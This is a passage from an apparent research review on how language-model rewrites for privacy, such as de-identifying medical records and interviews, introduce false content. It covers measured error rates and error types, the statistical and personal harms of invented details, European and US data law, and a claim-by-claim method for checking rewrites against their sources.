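Part of the disagreement about the loop comes from raters answering different questions. Li and colleagues asked whether the rewrite added or changed a fact "so it is false", while Loiseau and colleagues asked, more strictly, about anything the original did not support. Suppose a rewrite of the Lund record said that the patient stopped her antidepressant on her doctor's advice. The record doesn't mention advice, so the addition is an error by the stricter standard, but a rater answering Li and colleagues' question might accept it because it could well be true. A privacy rewrite has to meet the stricter standard.

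The two studies also counted votes differently. Loiseau and colleagues averaged all the answers, so a single mistaken objection lowered the score. Li and colleagues used the most common answer, which removes many mistaken objections. If three raters each wrongly object to 16% of clean texts, a majority would reject only about 7% of them.

Allowing for small samples narrows the gap further. The interval for the loop in the interview study starts at 54%. In the other study, the true value behind the estimate of 0.42 could plausibly be between 0.32 and 0.52, or 38% to 62% after correcting for mistaken objections. The two ranges overlap, so the true rates could be equal, but only if both are near the edge of their ranges.

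Shen and colleagues, whose model judge scored the loop above 0.99, found that it did better than RUPTA on their Reddit-style comments. Loiseau and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.42 for the loop and 0.70 for RUPTA. A stricter judge should lower both scores without changing their order, so a difference in strictness can't explain the reversal by itself.

The texts may explain it. Loiseau and colleagues note that RUPTA's design suits biographies, and in their automatic tests they used it only on biographies. A biography also packs many dates, posts and achievements into a few lines, and the model may remember its subject from training. Both give a rewriter more chances to replace a fact with a wrong one than it would have with a comment about shopping or weekend plans. The underlying models also differed: GPT-4.1 in the interview study, GPT-5 in the study of biographies and prompts, and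 DeepSeek-V3.2 for the comments. None of the studies varied the text and the model separately, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The model judge may also have missed errors. Shen and colleagues had ten people rate 100 samples from each of their two collections, but the raters scored fidelity to meaning and intent, not whether the text contained invented content. On a scale from 1 to 10, the loop averaged 6.74 and RUPTA 6.45. Azure's masking tool invents nothing but averaged only 4.22, so these ratings mostly reflect lost meaning and can't confirm the judge's scores of 0.99.

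An organization that plans to use the loop therefore can't take an error rate from the literature and has to rate a sample of its own rewrites. The results will be more useful if it uses the stricter question.

### De-identified hospital records

Hospitals usually want a language model only to replace the names, dates and numbers in a record with labels and leave the rest unchanged. Any new text other than the labels is an error, so additions are easy to define.

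*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared four purpose-built tools and five general language models on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from hospitals in Oxford. The researchers read 50 outputs for each model and prompt setting. Every output they examined from the small model Gemma-7b contained invented material. One added a "prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back", and another added a promise that the patient would have a doctor's appointment the next day. Both additions would look normal in a medical record, and a researcher studying injuries would have no reason to doubt the first.

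Two other small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B, mostly added text that nobody would mistake for a record, such as comments on the task or long strings of punctuation. These additions disappeared once the prompt included ten worked examples. The researchers saw no hallucinations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the purpose-built tools, but finding none in 50 outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

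The small models also deleted too much. With five examples in the prompt, only 7.7% of the words that Llama-3-8B removed were identifying, and the others included diagnoses and symptoms. Readers could take a missing diagnosis to mean that the doctor found nothing, even if every remaining sentence in the record is true.

Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, got much better results from a small model by training it for the task. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 6,000 nurses' notes from the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital and tested it on 3,000 more. If a note contained identifying details, the model rewrote it with placeholders. If not, it returned only the word "ANONYMOUS". About 69% of the test notes contained no identifying details, so the model didn't need to regenerate their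 clinical text and risk inventing content.

The model removed all identifying details from 93% of the notes that contained any. The researchers checked whether the rest of the text had survived using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, and took scores above 0.986 as a sign of "no significant text alteration". They did not count false statements. A high score rules out wholesale invention like Gemma-7b's, but one wrong dose in a long note would barely lower it.

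### Summaries of medical consultations

The most careful counts of clinical errors come from summaries, where a model has more freedom than in de-identification. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 25 transcripts of primary care consultations into doctors' notes, using 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. TORTUS, the company behind the study, says the model was GPT-4. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

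| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors that could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

An error rate of 1.47% per sentence adds up over a whole note. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰). For a 29-sentence note, the average length in the study, the chance would be 35%.

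In practice errors cluster, so fewer notes would contain one than if errors were spread evenly, and those notes would contain more. The workflow was one cause of clustering. In one of the 18 setups, the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This setup produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. A setup in which the model wrote the note directly from the transcript, with a structured prompt, produced 9. The extra step apparently created another opportunity for errors, although it had looked like a safeguard. Privacy methods that rewrite a text several times may carry the same risk, but Asgari and colleagues did not test any.

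Changes to the prompt also seemed to help. The structured prompt called every decision "life or death" and forbade the model to add anything. A later version dropped the dramatic wording and asked the model to preserve quantities, include important negative findings and write "unknown" where the transcript gave no status for a problem. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The fall in omissions is better evidence that precise instructions work better than urgent ones, because there were very few major hallucinations with either prompt.

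Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a note written by a clinician contains at least one error and four omissions on average. Their model's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. These figures are only loosely comparable because the studies counted errors differently, but they show that a source document may already be wrong before a model rewrites it.

Other summarizing tasks have had higher hallucination rates. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports rates of 23% to 25% for summaries of a stroke procedure in which doctors remove a clot from an artery in the brain. In 45% of these hallucinations, the summary gave the wrong side of the body, and in another 31% it gave the wrong reopened vessel. Reports of this procedure repeat "left", "right" and many similar vessel names, which may make these terms easy to confuse.

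A model can also make fewer errors by writing less. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, GPT-4 produced four hallucinations when summarizing intensive care records, while two other models produced none. But those two left out more of the record, so they had fewer statements to get wrong. Leaving out more can be reasonable in a privacy rewrite if what remains is enough for the reader's purpose.

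Many clinical studies do not report how often hallucinations occur. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had counted hallucinations or errors.

Hallucination rates from summarization don't carry over directly to privacy rewriting. A rewrite stays closer to its source than a clinical note does to a conversation, which should leave less room for error. But privacy rewriting requires the model to change details that a summary would copy. The clinical models described here also have newer successors that are generally more accurate. The 1.47% figure is best read as evidence that errors can be rare per sentence and still common across a set of documents.

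### Kinds of error

Most of the errors in these studies change only one relation or detail in a sentence. The table sorts them by what changes. The examples in the last column are fictional.

| What changes | Example from the studies | The same error in the Lund record |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Doctoral research near its end becomes a finished project | "Stopped taking" becomes "plans to stop taking" |
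| Role | A supervisor becomes a colleague | A nurse becomes a doctor |
| Number | A model invents a score on a memory test | Two falls become one |
| Time order | Drugs from intensive care are still to stop after discharge | The falls come after she stopped the drug |
| Cause | A style of hair "because everything's bigger in Texas" becomes one that follows a trend | Dizziness becomes the cause of a fall |
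| Negation | A patient with a central line becomes one who should not have one | "Stopped" becomes "did not stop" |
| Added event | An injury appears a month before the scan | A broken wrist appears after the second fall |

The errors of status and role come from AURA. Li and colleagues paraphrased both passages so that nobody could search for the originals. In the first, the interviewee said roughly, "I am nearing the end of my doctoral research," and the rewrite read, "I recently finished a research project." Replacing the doctorate with a research project is a fair generalization that hides an identifying detail, but changing "nearing the end" to "finished" makes the sentence false and hides very little. "I am nearing the end of a research project" would have protected the speaker just as well.

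In the other passage, "My supervisor suggested this during a graduate course project" became "A colleague suggested this during a larger research effort". A colleague is usually an equal, so the rewrite changes the relationship instead of generalizing it. It also turns the course project into something bigger. "Someone I worked with suggested this during a project" would have been vaguer but still true. In a study of how students learn to use AI, this error would remove a teacher's influence from the data.

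Raters judged both rewritten passages unfaithful. The rewrites still received credit on the test for retained content because it covered other facts, which they had kept: the first speaker checked AI output by hand, and the second used AI to review literature.

By contrast, AURA turned another interviewee's specialized field of physical science into "computer simulation work". Li and colleagues class this as a loss of context that need not be false. The description is faithful only if the person did simulations, so a reviewer would need the full interview to decide.

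Identifying number errors takes no such judgment, but they are easy to miss because an invented number looks like a real one. In one study covered by the Alzheimer's review, GPT-4 invented 3 scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common test of memory and thinking, and LLaMA-2 invented 27. Models summarizing the stroke procedure also gave a wrong time between the start of the operation and the return of blood flow. In one case, a model made a status error by recording a successful operation as unsuccessful.

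A single wrong preposition can change the order of events. One error in the intensive care summaries was that two drugs supporting blood pressure were "to be discontinued after ICU discharge". This implies that the patient left intensive care still needing them, and was therefore much sicker than the record showed. In the Lund record, moving the falls from before the end of treatment to after it would make them look like a possible effect of withdrawal rather than a possible side effect of the drug.

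Of the studies covered here, only Asgari and colleagues give the share of each type. Of their 191 hallucinations, 82 (43%) were fabrications, 56 (30%) were negations, 33 (17%) were errors of context and 20 (10%) were errors about causes. Negations were surprisingly common for an error that reverses a sentence's meaning, possibly because doctors ask about many symptoms that patients don't have, so the model has to keep track of many denials.

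The mix of errors is probably different in privacy rewriting. A model rewriting a finished note has fewer gaps to fill with fabrications, but it has to reword jobs, relationships, places and dates, and AURA's two errors were in details of this kind. AURA's rewrites also lost more background facts about occupation than about anything else. Two examples can't establish a pattern, and none of the privacy studies sorted its errors by type. Until one does, a reviewer has reason to check first the details the model was told to disguise, and then the numbers, negations and causes in the surrounding text.

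## What false content does after release

An invented symptom in a patient's record misleads anyone who reads the record. If a model adds the same symptom to many records, it also makes the symptom seem more common than it is, even if every record looks normal.

### Researchers who count records

Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 rewritten records, and 500 of the originals (5%) mention dizziness. The rewriting model omits it from 50 of those, leaving 450, and adds it to 2% of the other 9,500, or 190 records. A researcher who searches the release finds dizziness in 640 records (6.4%), and about 30% of those mentions are false.

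The 2% does more damage than the 10% because it applies to 19 times as many records. Let p be the true share of records with the condition, m the share of true mentions that the model loses, and a the share of the remaining records to which it adds one. Then:

> observed share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × a

With m at 10% and a at 2%, the formula gives these results:

| True share | Observed share | Share of mentions that are false |
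|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |

False content distorts data on rare conditions most, and studying these conditions is often the reason for collecting so many records. In the bottom row, the total is nearly right because the lost mentions and the false additions almost cancel out, but one mention in twelve is still false.

A larger release doesn't correct the error. Chance moves the observed rate by about half a percentage point in either direction with 10,000 records, and by about 0.05 points with a million. The rate is centered on 6.4% in both cases, so the larger release makes the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

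Errors average out only if they are balanced in both directions. A model given one prompt tends to make the same mistake throughout, whereas a group of careless clerks might make many different ones. For example, when a text mentions an antidepressant, the model adds whatever usually accompanies one in its training text. The models trained under differential privacy similarly repeated false claims across responses.

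Errors can also distort comparisons between groups. If the model makes errors at the same rates in two hospitals with true shares of 5% and 10%, the observed shares are 6.4% and 10.8%, so a doubling looks like a rise of about 70%. Unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 5% of a hospital's sertraline patients and 5% of its other patients have dizziness. The model loses a tenth of the mentions in both groups but adds dizziness to 4% of the sertraline records that didn't mention it and only 1% of the others. The observed shares are then 8.3% and 5.5%, and sertraline seems to raise the risk by half. This difference comes from the model's training text, but few reviewers would question it because dizziness is a known side effect of sertraline.

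### The person in the record

If someone identifies the patient in a false record, she loses her privacy and also acquires a false history. Suppose a rewrite wrongly blames Maria Lund's falls on heavy drinking, and a colleague recognizes her from her job, her age and the month she stopped treatment. The colleague learns about her antidepressant and also wrongly believes that she drank heavily, because the details the colleague can confirm make the invented one more credible.

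ChatGPT produced a well-known example of this mixture when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked it what it knew about him. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a complaint announcement from the European privacy campaign group noyb, the answer said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children and sentenced to 21 years. It also correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. Holmen said that what scared him most was that someone could read the answer and believe it.

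Holmen found the false story by asking about himself, but a patient whose record was rewritten and released can't search for it by name and may not know that the release exists. If she does find her record, denying the false detail about drinking would confirm that the record is hers, which would also reveal that she took an antidepressant. If the released text is an interview, the organization may also have deleted the only document that could prove the interviewee right.

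False details don't reliably prevent this harm by making her unrecognizable. Someone who has matched her job, age and treatment may accept the part that doesn't fit. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, an identification technique can succeed without perfect accuracy, but its result must be close enough and certain enough for someone to single a person out and treat her differently.

### People who were never in the record

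An invented identity can match a real person. The fictional substitute "Karin Berg, 47, a pediatric nurse in Bodø" combines an ordinary Norwegian name with a common job and a real town. If each invented combination of name, town and job had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a real person, a release of 20,000 such records would match about 20 people, who may never have visited the hospital. Such matches are more likely when the substitutes are more realistic, and a label such as "PERSON 1" avoids them entirely.

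A changed detail can also point to the wrong person, even when the text contains no name. If a rewrite moves a 43-year-old pediatric nurse from Tromsø to Bodø, anyone trying to identify her will look among the nurses of Bodø. Clues planted on purpose, as in IncogniText, carry the same risk. Frikha and colleagues measured how often an attacker guessed the author's true attributes, which doesn't show how often a wrong guess would lead to somebody else.

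Other bystanders appear in the source, but in a different role. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a long-serving court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal because it confused him with the cases he had covered. A model that mixes up roles while rewriting a court file could likewise present a witness or an interpreter as a criminal. A model could also invent a violent husband to explain a nurse's falls, and anyone who identified the nurse could then identify the husband.

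### Models trained on the release

Most of the evidence on how anonymization affects model performance concerns the removal of names, not the addition of false facts. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models 6,210 test questions, both in their original form and with names and similar details replaced by numbered labels. Scores typically fell by less than 5 percentage points on school science, everyday reasoning and following instructions, but they fell by 22 to 47 points on a test that requires answers from retrieved documents. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, all five models did as well or better with the labels.

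Labels that kept different people and places distinct worked much better than a uniform "redacted" mark. Telling the model that its input had been anonymized made no clear difference. The models date from about 2024, and the experiment changed their prompts, not their training text.

Deußer and colleagues cite a study by Vakili and colleagues, who pseudonymized Swedish clinical text before training a model on it and found almost no change in performance. They contrast it with work by Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues, in which anonymization caused losses that varied across five clinical tasks. The Swedish result suggests that replacing names does little harm to training. It doesn't settle what happens when a rewrite changes symptoms or doses, because a patient's name is of little use in learning to recognize a diagnosis.

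Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training text, including those of invented symptoms. A model trained on the hospital's release would probably learn that 6.4% of patients are dizzy and that patients taking sertraline are dizzy more often than others. Errors can also build up across releases. If another organization rewrites the 10,000 records with the same error rates, 7.6% will mention dizziness, and nearly half of those mentions will be false.

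### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and organizations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. But the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. If nobody can identify Maria Lund from the rewrite, the false detail "caused by dizziness" doesn't breach the accuracy principle, even if it misleads researchers. A false record can also pass all of the EDPB's tests for anonymity, which check whether a record is unique, whether someone can link it to other data, and whether it allows inferences about a particular person.

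The EDPB counts anonymous data as personal again if better technology or newly available information makes identification likely, and the organization then becomes accountable for how it uses the data. If even one person in a data set is identifiable, the whole set counts as containing personal data unless the organization handles the parts separately. A detail the model invented could therefore create a legal problem years after release.

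Producing anonymous text is itself a regulated use of personal data. The clinic needs a legal basis for the rewriting and, because it involves health data, an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. It also has to document the process and its tests, and keep those records afterwards. The accuracy principle arguably already applies at this stage, while the clinic is still working with an identifiable patient's record, but the cases described below don't settle the point.

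Text can also be personal data for one organization and not for another. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this in a dispute about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymized, to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the writers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform the writers, but a lower court annulled that decision.

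The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) set aside the lower court's judgment because of errors about personal opinions and the duty to inform, but confirmed its view of pseudonymized data:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to analyze the comments' content, purpose or effect to show this.
- Pseudonymized data is not personal data for everyone in every case. If the safeguards really prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
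- The duty to inform people applies when an organization collects their data, and depends on whether that organization can identify them. It made no difference whether Deloitte could.

The CJEU sent the case back to the lower court. The dispute arose under the data protection regulation that governs EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

If a clinic keeps the list linking "Patient 0417" to Maria Lund, the rewrite is still personal data for the clinic. The accuracy principle should therefore still bind the clinic, even if a research institute that receives the text can't identify anyone and has no such duty. This is an inference from the judgment, which did not concern accuracy. The court also considers opinions closely linked to the people who express them, which matters when a rewrite changes why an interviewee distrusts a tool.

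The law may change. The European Commission proposed redefining personal data in line with this judgment. The EDPB and the EDPS expressed unease about the proposal in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. Member states later chose to keep the current definition and, as White reports, to add standards for pseudonymization. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

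### Complaints about invented facts

Complaints about false statements from chatbots have not yet produced a ruling on whether such statements breach the accuracy principle. In April 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it. Austria's regulator decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the case as pending, and its last entry, from January 2025, records progress at the Irish regulator.

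noyb filed Holmen's complaint in Norway in March 2025, asking for deletion of the false output, changes to the model and a fine. Ireland's regulator took over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing. ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story after OpenAI let it search the web, but noyb argues that the false data may remain inside the model and that a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't satisfy the law. If regulators agree, a general warning attached to a rewritten data set would not be enough either, as long as the people in it are identifiable.

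Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, the court held that authority over the case had passed to Ireland before the Italian decision, and it didn't examine the alleged violations. Those concerned a data breach, the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, so examining them would probably not have settled the question of invented facts.

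Some invented statements about identifiable people may not be personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), says the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. On that view, invented statements about a patient in a rewritten medical record are clearly personal data, because the record presents everything in it as fact. The answer is less clear when a model invents a name that happens to belong to a real person. If the invented name is Karin Berg, a reader may take the record to be about a real Karin Berg, even though nobody collected any data about her.

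### De-identification in US health law

The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), also doesn't require de-identified records to be accurate. Its two routes to de-identification, an expert's certificate and the removal of 18 listed identifiers, concern only whether patients can be identified. A record that changes a broken arm to bird flu can qualify as de-identified, and the change may even make the patient harder to recognize. A researcher therefore can't tell from a hospital's certificate of de-identification whether the diagnoses are right.

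### When false details are deliberate

False content can also protect people, which is a good argument for using more of it. If everything in a release is true, anyone who identifies a patient learns the truth about her. Including some false content lets her deny any particular detail.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish whether each patient drinks heavily, and 10% of them do. For each patient, a program keeps the true answer with a probability of 75% and reverses it otherwise. The published share of heavy drinkers is then 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 30%, and only a quarter of the entries marked "heavy drinker" are right. A colleague who sees that label in Maria Lund's entry should still think that she probably isn't one. In differential privacy terms, this procedure has an ε of about 1.1, because either published answer is at most three times as likely under one truth as under the other.

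Researchers lose surprisingly little. They know the program's probabilities, so they can solve the earlier formula for the true share:

> p = (observed share − a) ÷ (1 − m − a)

Here m and a are both 25%, so p is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.50, which gives the correct 10%. The estimate is less precise than one from unaltered answers, but a larger sample makes up for the lost precision. Statistical agencies rely on the same principle. The US Census Bureau added random noise to most of the counts it published from the 2020 census and documented how it did so.

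European guidance gives this argument some support. In one EDPB example, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organization but gets only one right, and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't regard this as an effective way to identify anyone, so uncertainty about which details are true can be a safeguard.

Both benefits of deliberate noise depend on readers knowing about it, so the case for it doesn't extend to accidental hallucination. Lund can plausibly deny the drinking only if her colleague knows that most such entries are false. Researchers need to know the error rates to recover the true share. For the hospital's dizziness figure, the right rates give (0.064 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or 5%. A researcher who guesses that the rate of additions is 1% instead of 2% gets 6.1%, and one who guesses 3% gets 3.9%.

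A statistical agency can also make its noise independent of everything else in the record, while a model's inventions depend on the record's content. The model added dizziness to one group four times as often, so a single correction can't repair the comparison between sertraline patients and others. Accidental errors also aren't placed where they would protect privacy. Adding "caused by dizziness" doesn't make Lund harder to recognize, and the EDPB warns that it is hard to judge whether inaccuracies are large enough to stop someone from linking a record to other data.

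The hospital can measure some of the error the model adds, however. If it checks 950 records without dizziness and finds that the model added it to 19 of them, it can publish an addition rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Even if the loss rate is known exactly, the true share of patients with dizziness could then be between about 3.8% and 5.8%. A published rate is much better than none, but it covers only one symptom, and the hospital would have to repeat the count for every other fact that researchers might study. It also doesn't help someone who reads a single record, because no correction can show whether that patient was dizzy.

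For some training data, realism matters more than truth. A program trained to find names in clinical notes needs text with convincing names in the usual places, but Karin Berg doesn't have to be a real person. The same is true for a model trained to recognize angry customers. In the sentiment test described earlier, realistic substitutes worked far better than deletion. Nobody needs to estimate an error rate for these names, because they won't be counted. The developer still has to restrict the data to that use, because any false doses and symptoms will matter if someone later trains a model on the same notes to predict side effects.

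## Checking a rewritten document against its source

A clinic can find the false statements in a rewrite only by comparing it with the original record, so it has to do this before anyone deletes the record. Rewrites by current models still need this check. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarize a document they are given. The latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

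For one sentence, reading both texts side by side is enough. For a long file, a reviewer needs a procedure that doesn't depend on noticing errors in fluent prose:

1. A program marks every place where the rewrite differs from the source, including deletions.
2. A person or a model splits the changed sentences into atomic claims.
3. A checker compares each claim with the source and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported.
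4. Someone with permission to see the source decides the doubtful cases.
5. That person corrects, broadens or deletes each claim that failed.
6. The checker runs again on the corrected text, and so does the test for identifying details.

### The procedure on the Lund record

The flawed rewrite of Maria Lund's record reads:

> A healthcare worker in her forties stopped taking an antidepressant after a single fall caused by dizziness.

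Widely available software called a diff can do the first step, and Li and colleagues use one in AURA to find the words to mask. A diff marks only a few spans in a masked record, but here it marks almost everything except "stopped taking" and "after", so the reviewer has to check the whole sentence. That would be necessary even if only one word had changed, because one word can alter what the others mean. The diff also has to show which words were deleted from the source, since a missing "not" leaves no trace in the rewrite.

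Splitting the sentence gives seven claims:

| Claim in the rewrite | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient works in healthcare | "Pediatric nurse" | Supported |
| The patient is in her forties | "43" | Supported |
| The patient is a woman | The first name Maria | Doubtful |
| The patient stopped taking an antidepressant | "Stopped taking sertraline" | Supported |
| The patient stopped after falling | "After two falls" | Supported |
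| The patient fell exactly once | "Two falls" | Contradicted |
| Dizziness caused the fall | No cause | Unsupported |

Splitting the rewrite into claims needs care. If the sixth claim were just "the patient fell", the checker would correctly accept it and miss the error. Each claim also has to make sense alone, because nobody can check "it was caused by dizziness" without knowing what "it" is. Automatic splitting works fairly well. For *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rated the lists of claims an automatic system had extracted from 20 hospital summaries, and gave 19 of them at least 4 out of 5 for faithfulness. A list with one wrong or missing claim can still get a 4, so a reviewer should compare the list with the rewrite before relying on it.

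The prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) is a good model for the third step. It includes three labels much like these and an instruction not to use outside clinical knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible. Without that rule, a checker might accept a claim of dizziness because sertraline often causes it. The checker may still use its knowledge of what words mean, which it needs to recognize sertraline as an antidepressant.

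The prompt also treats certainty as part of a claim, so "may have stopped taking an antidepressant" would contradict the record. It counts "a different value" as a contradiction, so a checker could flag "in her forties" when the record has 43. For privacy rewrites, the prompt needs an example or two of acceptable generalizations, which should prevent this.

A clinician reviews the doubtful claim that Maria is a woman. Her name makes this very likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the clinician can check the rest of the file. If the answer isn't there, the rewrite can use "in their forties", which leaves gender unspecified.

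Both errors are easy to repair. "A single fall" becomes "two falls", or "a fall" if the exact number could help someone recognize her. "Caused by dizziness" has to go, because the record supports no cause, however vaguely stated. The result is the faithful version:

> A healthcare worker in her forties stopped taking an antidepressant after two falls.

The reviewer should edit only the words that failed the check, because asking a model to rewrite the sentence again could introduce another hallucination. The second check must compare the edited text with the original record, not the previous draft. It must also cover privacy, because the repair put a detail from the record back into the text. If a differential privacy method produced the rewrite, its guarantee doesn't cover corrections based on the record.

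### Entailment in both directions

Testing for truth and testing for privacy use the same relation in opposite directions. The record has to entail every claim in the rewrite, or the rewrite contains something the record doesn't support. The rewrite must not entail the identifying details of the record, or it has failed to hide them. Four possible rewrites show how the tests combine:

| Rewrite | Does the record entail it? | Does it entail "a pediatric nurse in Tromsø"? | Result |
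|---|---|---|---|
| A pediatric nurse in Tromsø stopped taking sertraline. | Yes | Yes | True but identifying |
| A pediatric nurse in Tromsø stopped taking insulin. | No | Yes | False and identifying |
| A healthcare worker stopped taking an antidepressant after a single fall. | No | No | Hides her job and town, but false |
| A healthcare worker stopped taking an antidepressant after two falls. | Yes | No | Passes both tests |

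If the record and the rewrite entailed each other, they would mean the same thing and the rewrite would hide nothing. A good privacy rewrite therefore has to lose information, so a checker that requires equivalence will reject it.

Huang and colleagues built an automatic version of the privacy test. A small entailment model checks whether the rewrite entails a personal fact, and the rewrite passes if it doesn't. The results broadly followed human judgments, with a correlation of 0.70, but the test passed far too many rewrites. When GPT-4 was told to delete the fact, 90% of its rewrites passed, but student raters found the fact completely hidden in only 49%. For a tool that masks names and similar items, 56% of rewrites passed, but the raters found the fact completely hidden in none of them. A later system, from *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), scored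 93% on the same kind of test, and that score may also overstate its protection.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, even the original sentence, "I have two teenage boys", doesn't strictly entail the personal fact "I am a single mom of two boys", because it doesn't reveal that the speaker is single or a mother. A rewrite can therefore pass an entailment check while revealing most of what it should hide. Splitting the fact into atomic claims fixes this, since "I have two teenage boys" clearly entails "the speaker has two sons".

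*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) splits the source into claims. Its simulated attacker knows reworded versions of three claims about a person and uses them to find the closest match among the released records. A language model then judges how much of each original claim the matching record reveals. On patient descriptions from medical exam questions, the attacker could infer 74% of the information after Azure's masking tool had processed the text, compared with 85% from the unaltered text.

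The 74% includes symptoms and test results, which a researcher would want to keep, so it doesn't measure failure by itself. A clinic should run the test only on the details it has decided to hide. For Lund, these would be her name, exact age, specialty, town and the month she stopped treatment. The rewrite should keep the two falls. A rewrite that passes the test may still be unsafe, because an attacker with web search could combine the remaining details to identify the patient.

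### Why common scores miss errors

Most software for evaluating rewrites gives one score for the whole text. BLEU, a common score, starts with the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the source, and the same share for its runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and reduces the result if the rewrite is shorter than the source.

Suppose a 200-word note contains "patient denies chest pain" and the rewrite changes only "denies" to "reports". The note now describes a possible heart problem. Assuming that the changed word is in the middle of the note and doesn't match anything elsewhere, BLEU barely changes:

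| Length of run | Runs in the note | Runs containing the changed word | Share that still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 2 words | 199 | 2 | 99.0% |
| 3 words | 198 | 3 | 98.5% |
| 4 words | 197 | 4 | 98.0% |

> BLEU = (0.995 × 0.990 × 0.985 × 0.980)^(1/4) ≈ 0.987

That is just above 0.986, the score that Dorémus and colleagues took as a sign that de-identification had not significantly altered their hospital notes. Their model may well have kept the notes accurate, but we can't confirm that from the score.

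BLEU also gives lower scores for changes that privacy requires. In the faithful rewrite of the Lund record, 7 of the 13 words occur in the original. A version that copied the record but changed "stopped" to "started" would keep 16 of 17 words, including her name. In Shen and colleagues' tests on their first collection, RUPTA had a higher BLEU score than the attack-and-rewrite loop (0.745 against 0.622) but did worse at avoiding hallucination.

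Embedding similarity was meant to handle differences in wording. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject score high even if they share few words, so "denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain" can score high despite having opposite meanings. Averaging the scores of all the sentences makes the difference even smaller. If 19 sentences in a note score 1.0 and the reversed one scores 0.8, the average is 0.99. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that differences in fidelity were up to 28 times smaller when scored by automatic similarity measures than when judged by human evaluators.

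Perplexity reflects how predictable a text is and doesn't involve the source. It can detect garbled output but not a plausible invention, which is also predictable. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned under differential privacy often wrote articles with lower perplexity than the model trained without it, although the source supported fewer of the claims in those articles.

These scores are still useful for finding badly damaged documents among thousands. A BLEU score of 0.3 on a text that should only have had names masked means something went wrong. Individual claims still need checking even when the score is high.

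### FActScore

The best-known method based on atomic claims is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed it for biographies written by language models, using Wikipedia as the source. They chose claims instead of sentences because a sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The score is simple:

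> FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text

If the reviewer accepts that the patient is a woman, five of the seven claims in the flawed rewrite are supported, for a score of 71%. The repaired version scores 100%.

Two features of FActScore suit privacy rewriting. It checks claims against a chosen source rather than against the world, so a true statement about sertraline fails if the record doesn't contain it. It also scores only the claims the text makes, so leaving out Tromsø doesn't lower the score. But a rewrite that says only "a person received medical care" also scores 100%, so an organization needs a separate measure of how much useful content survives.

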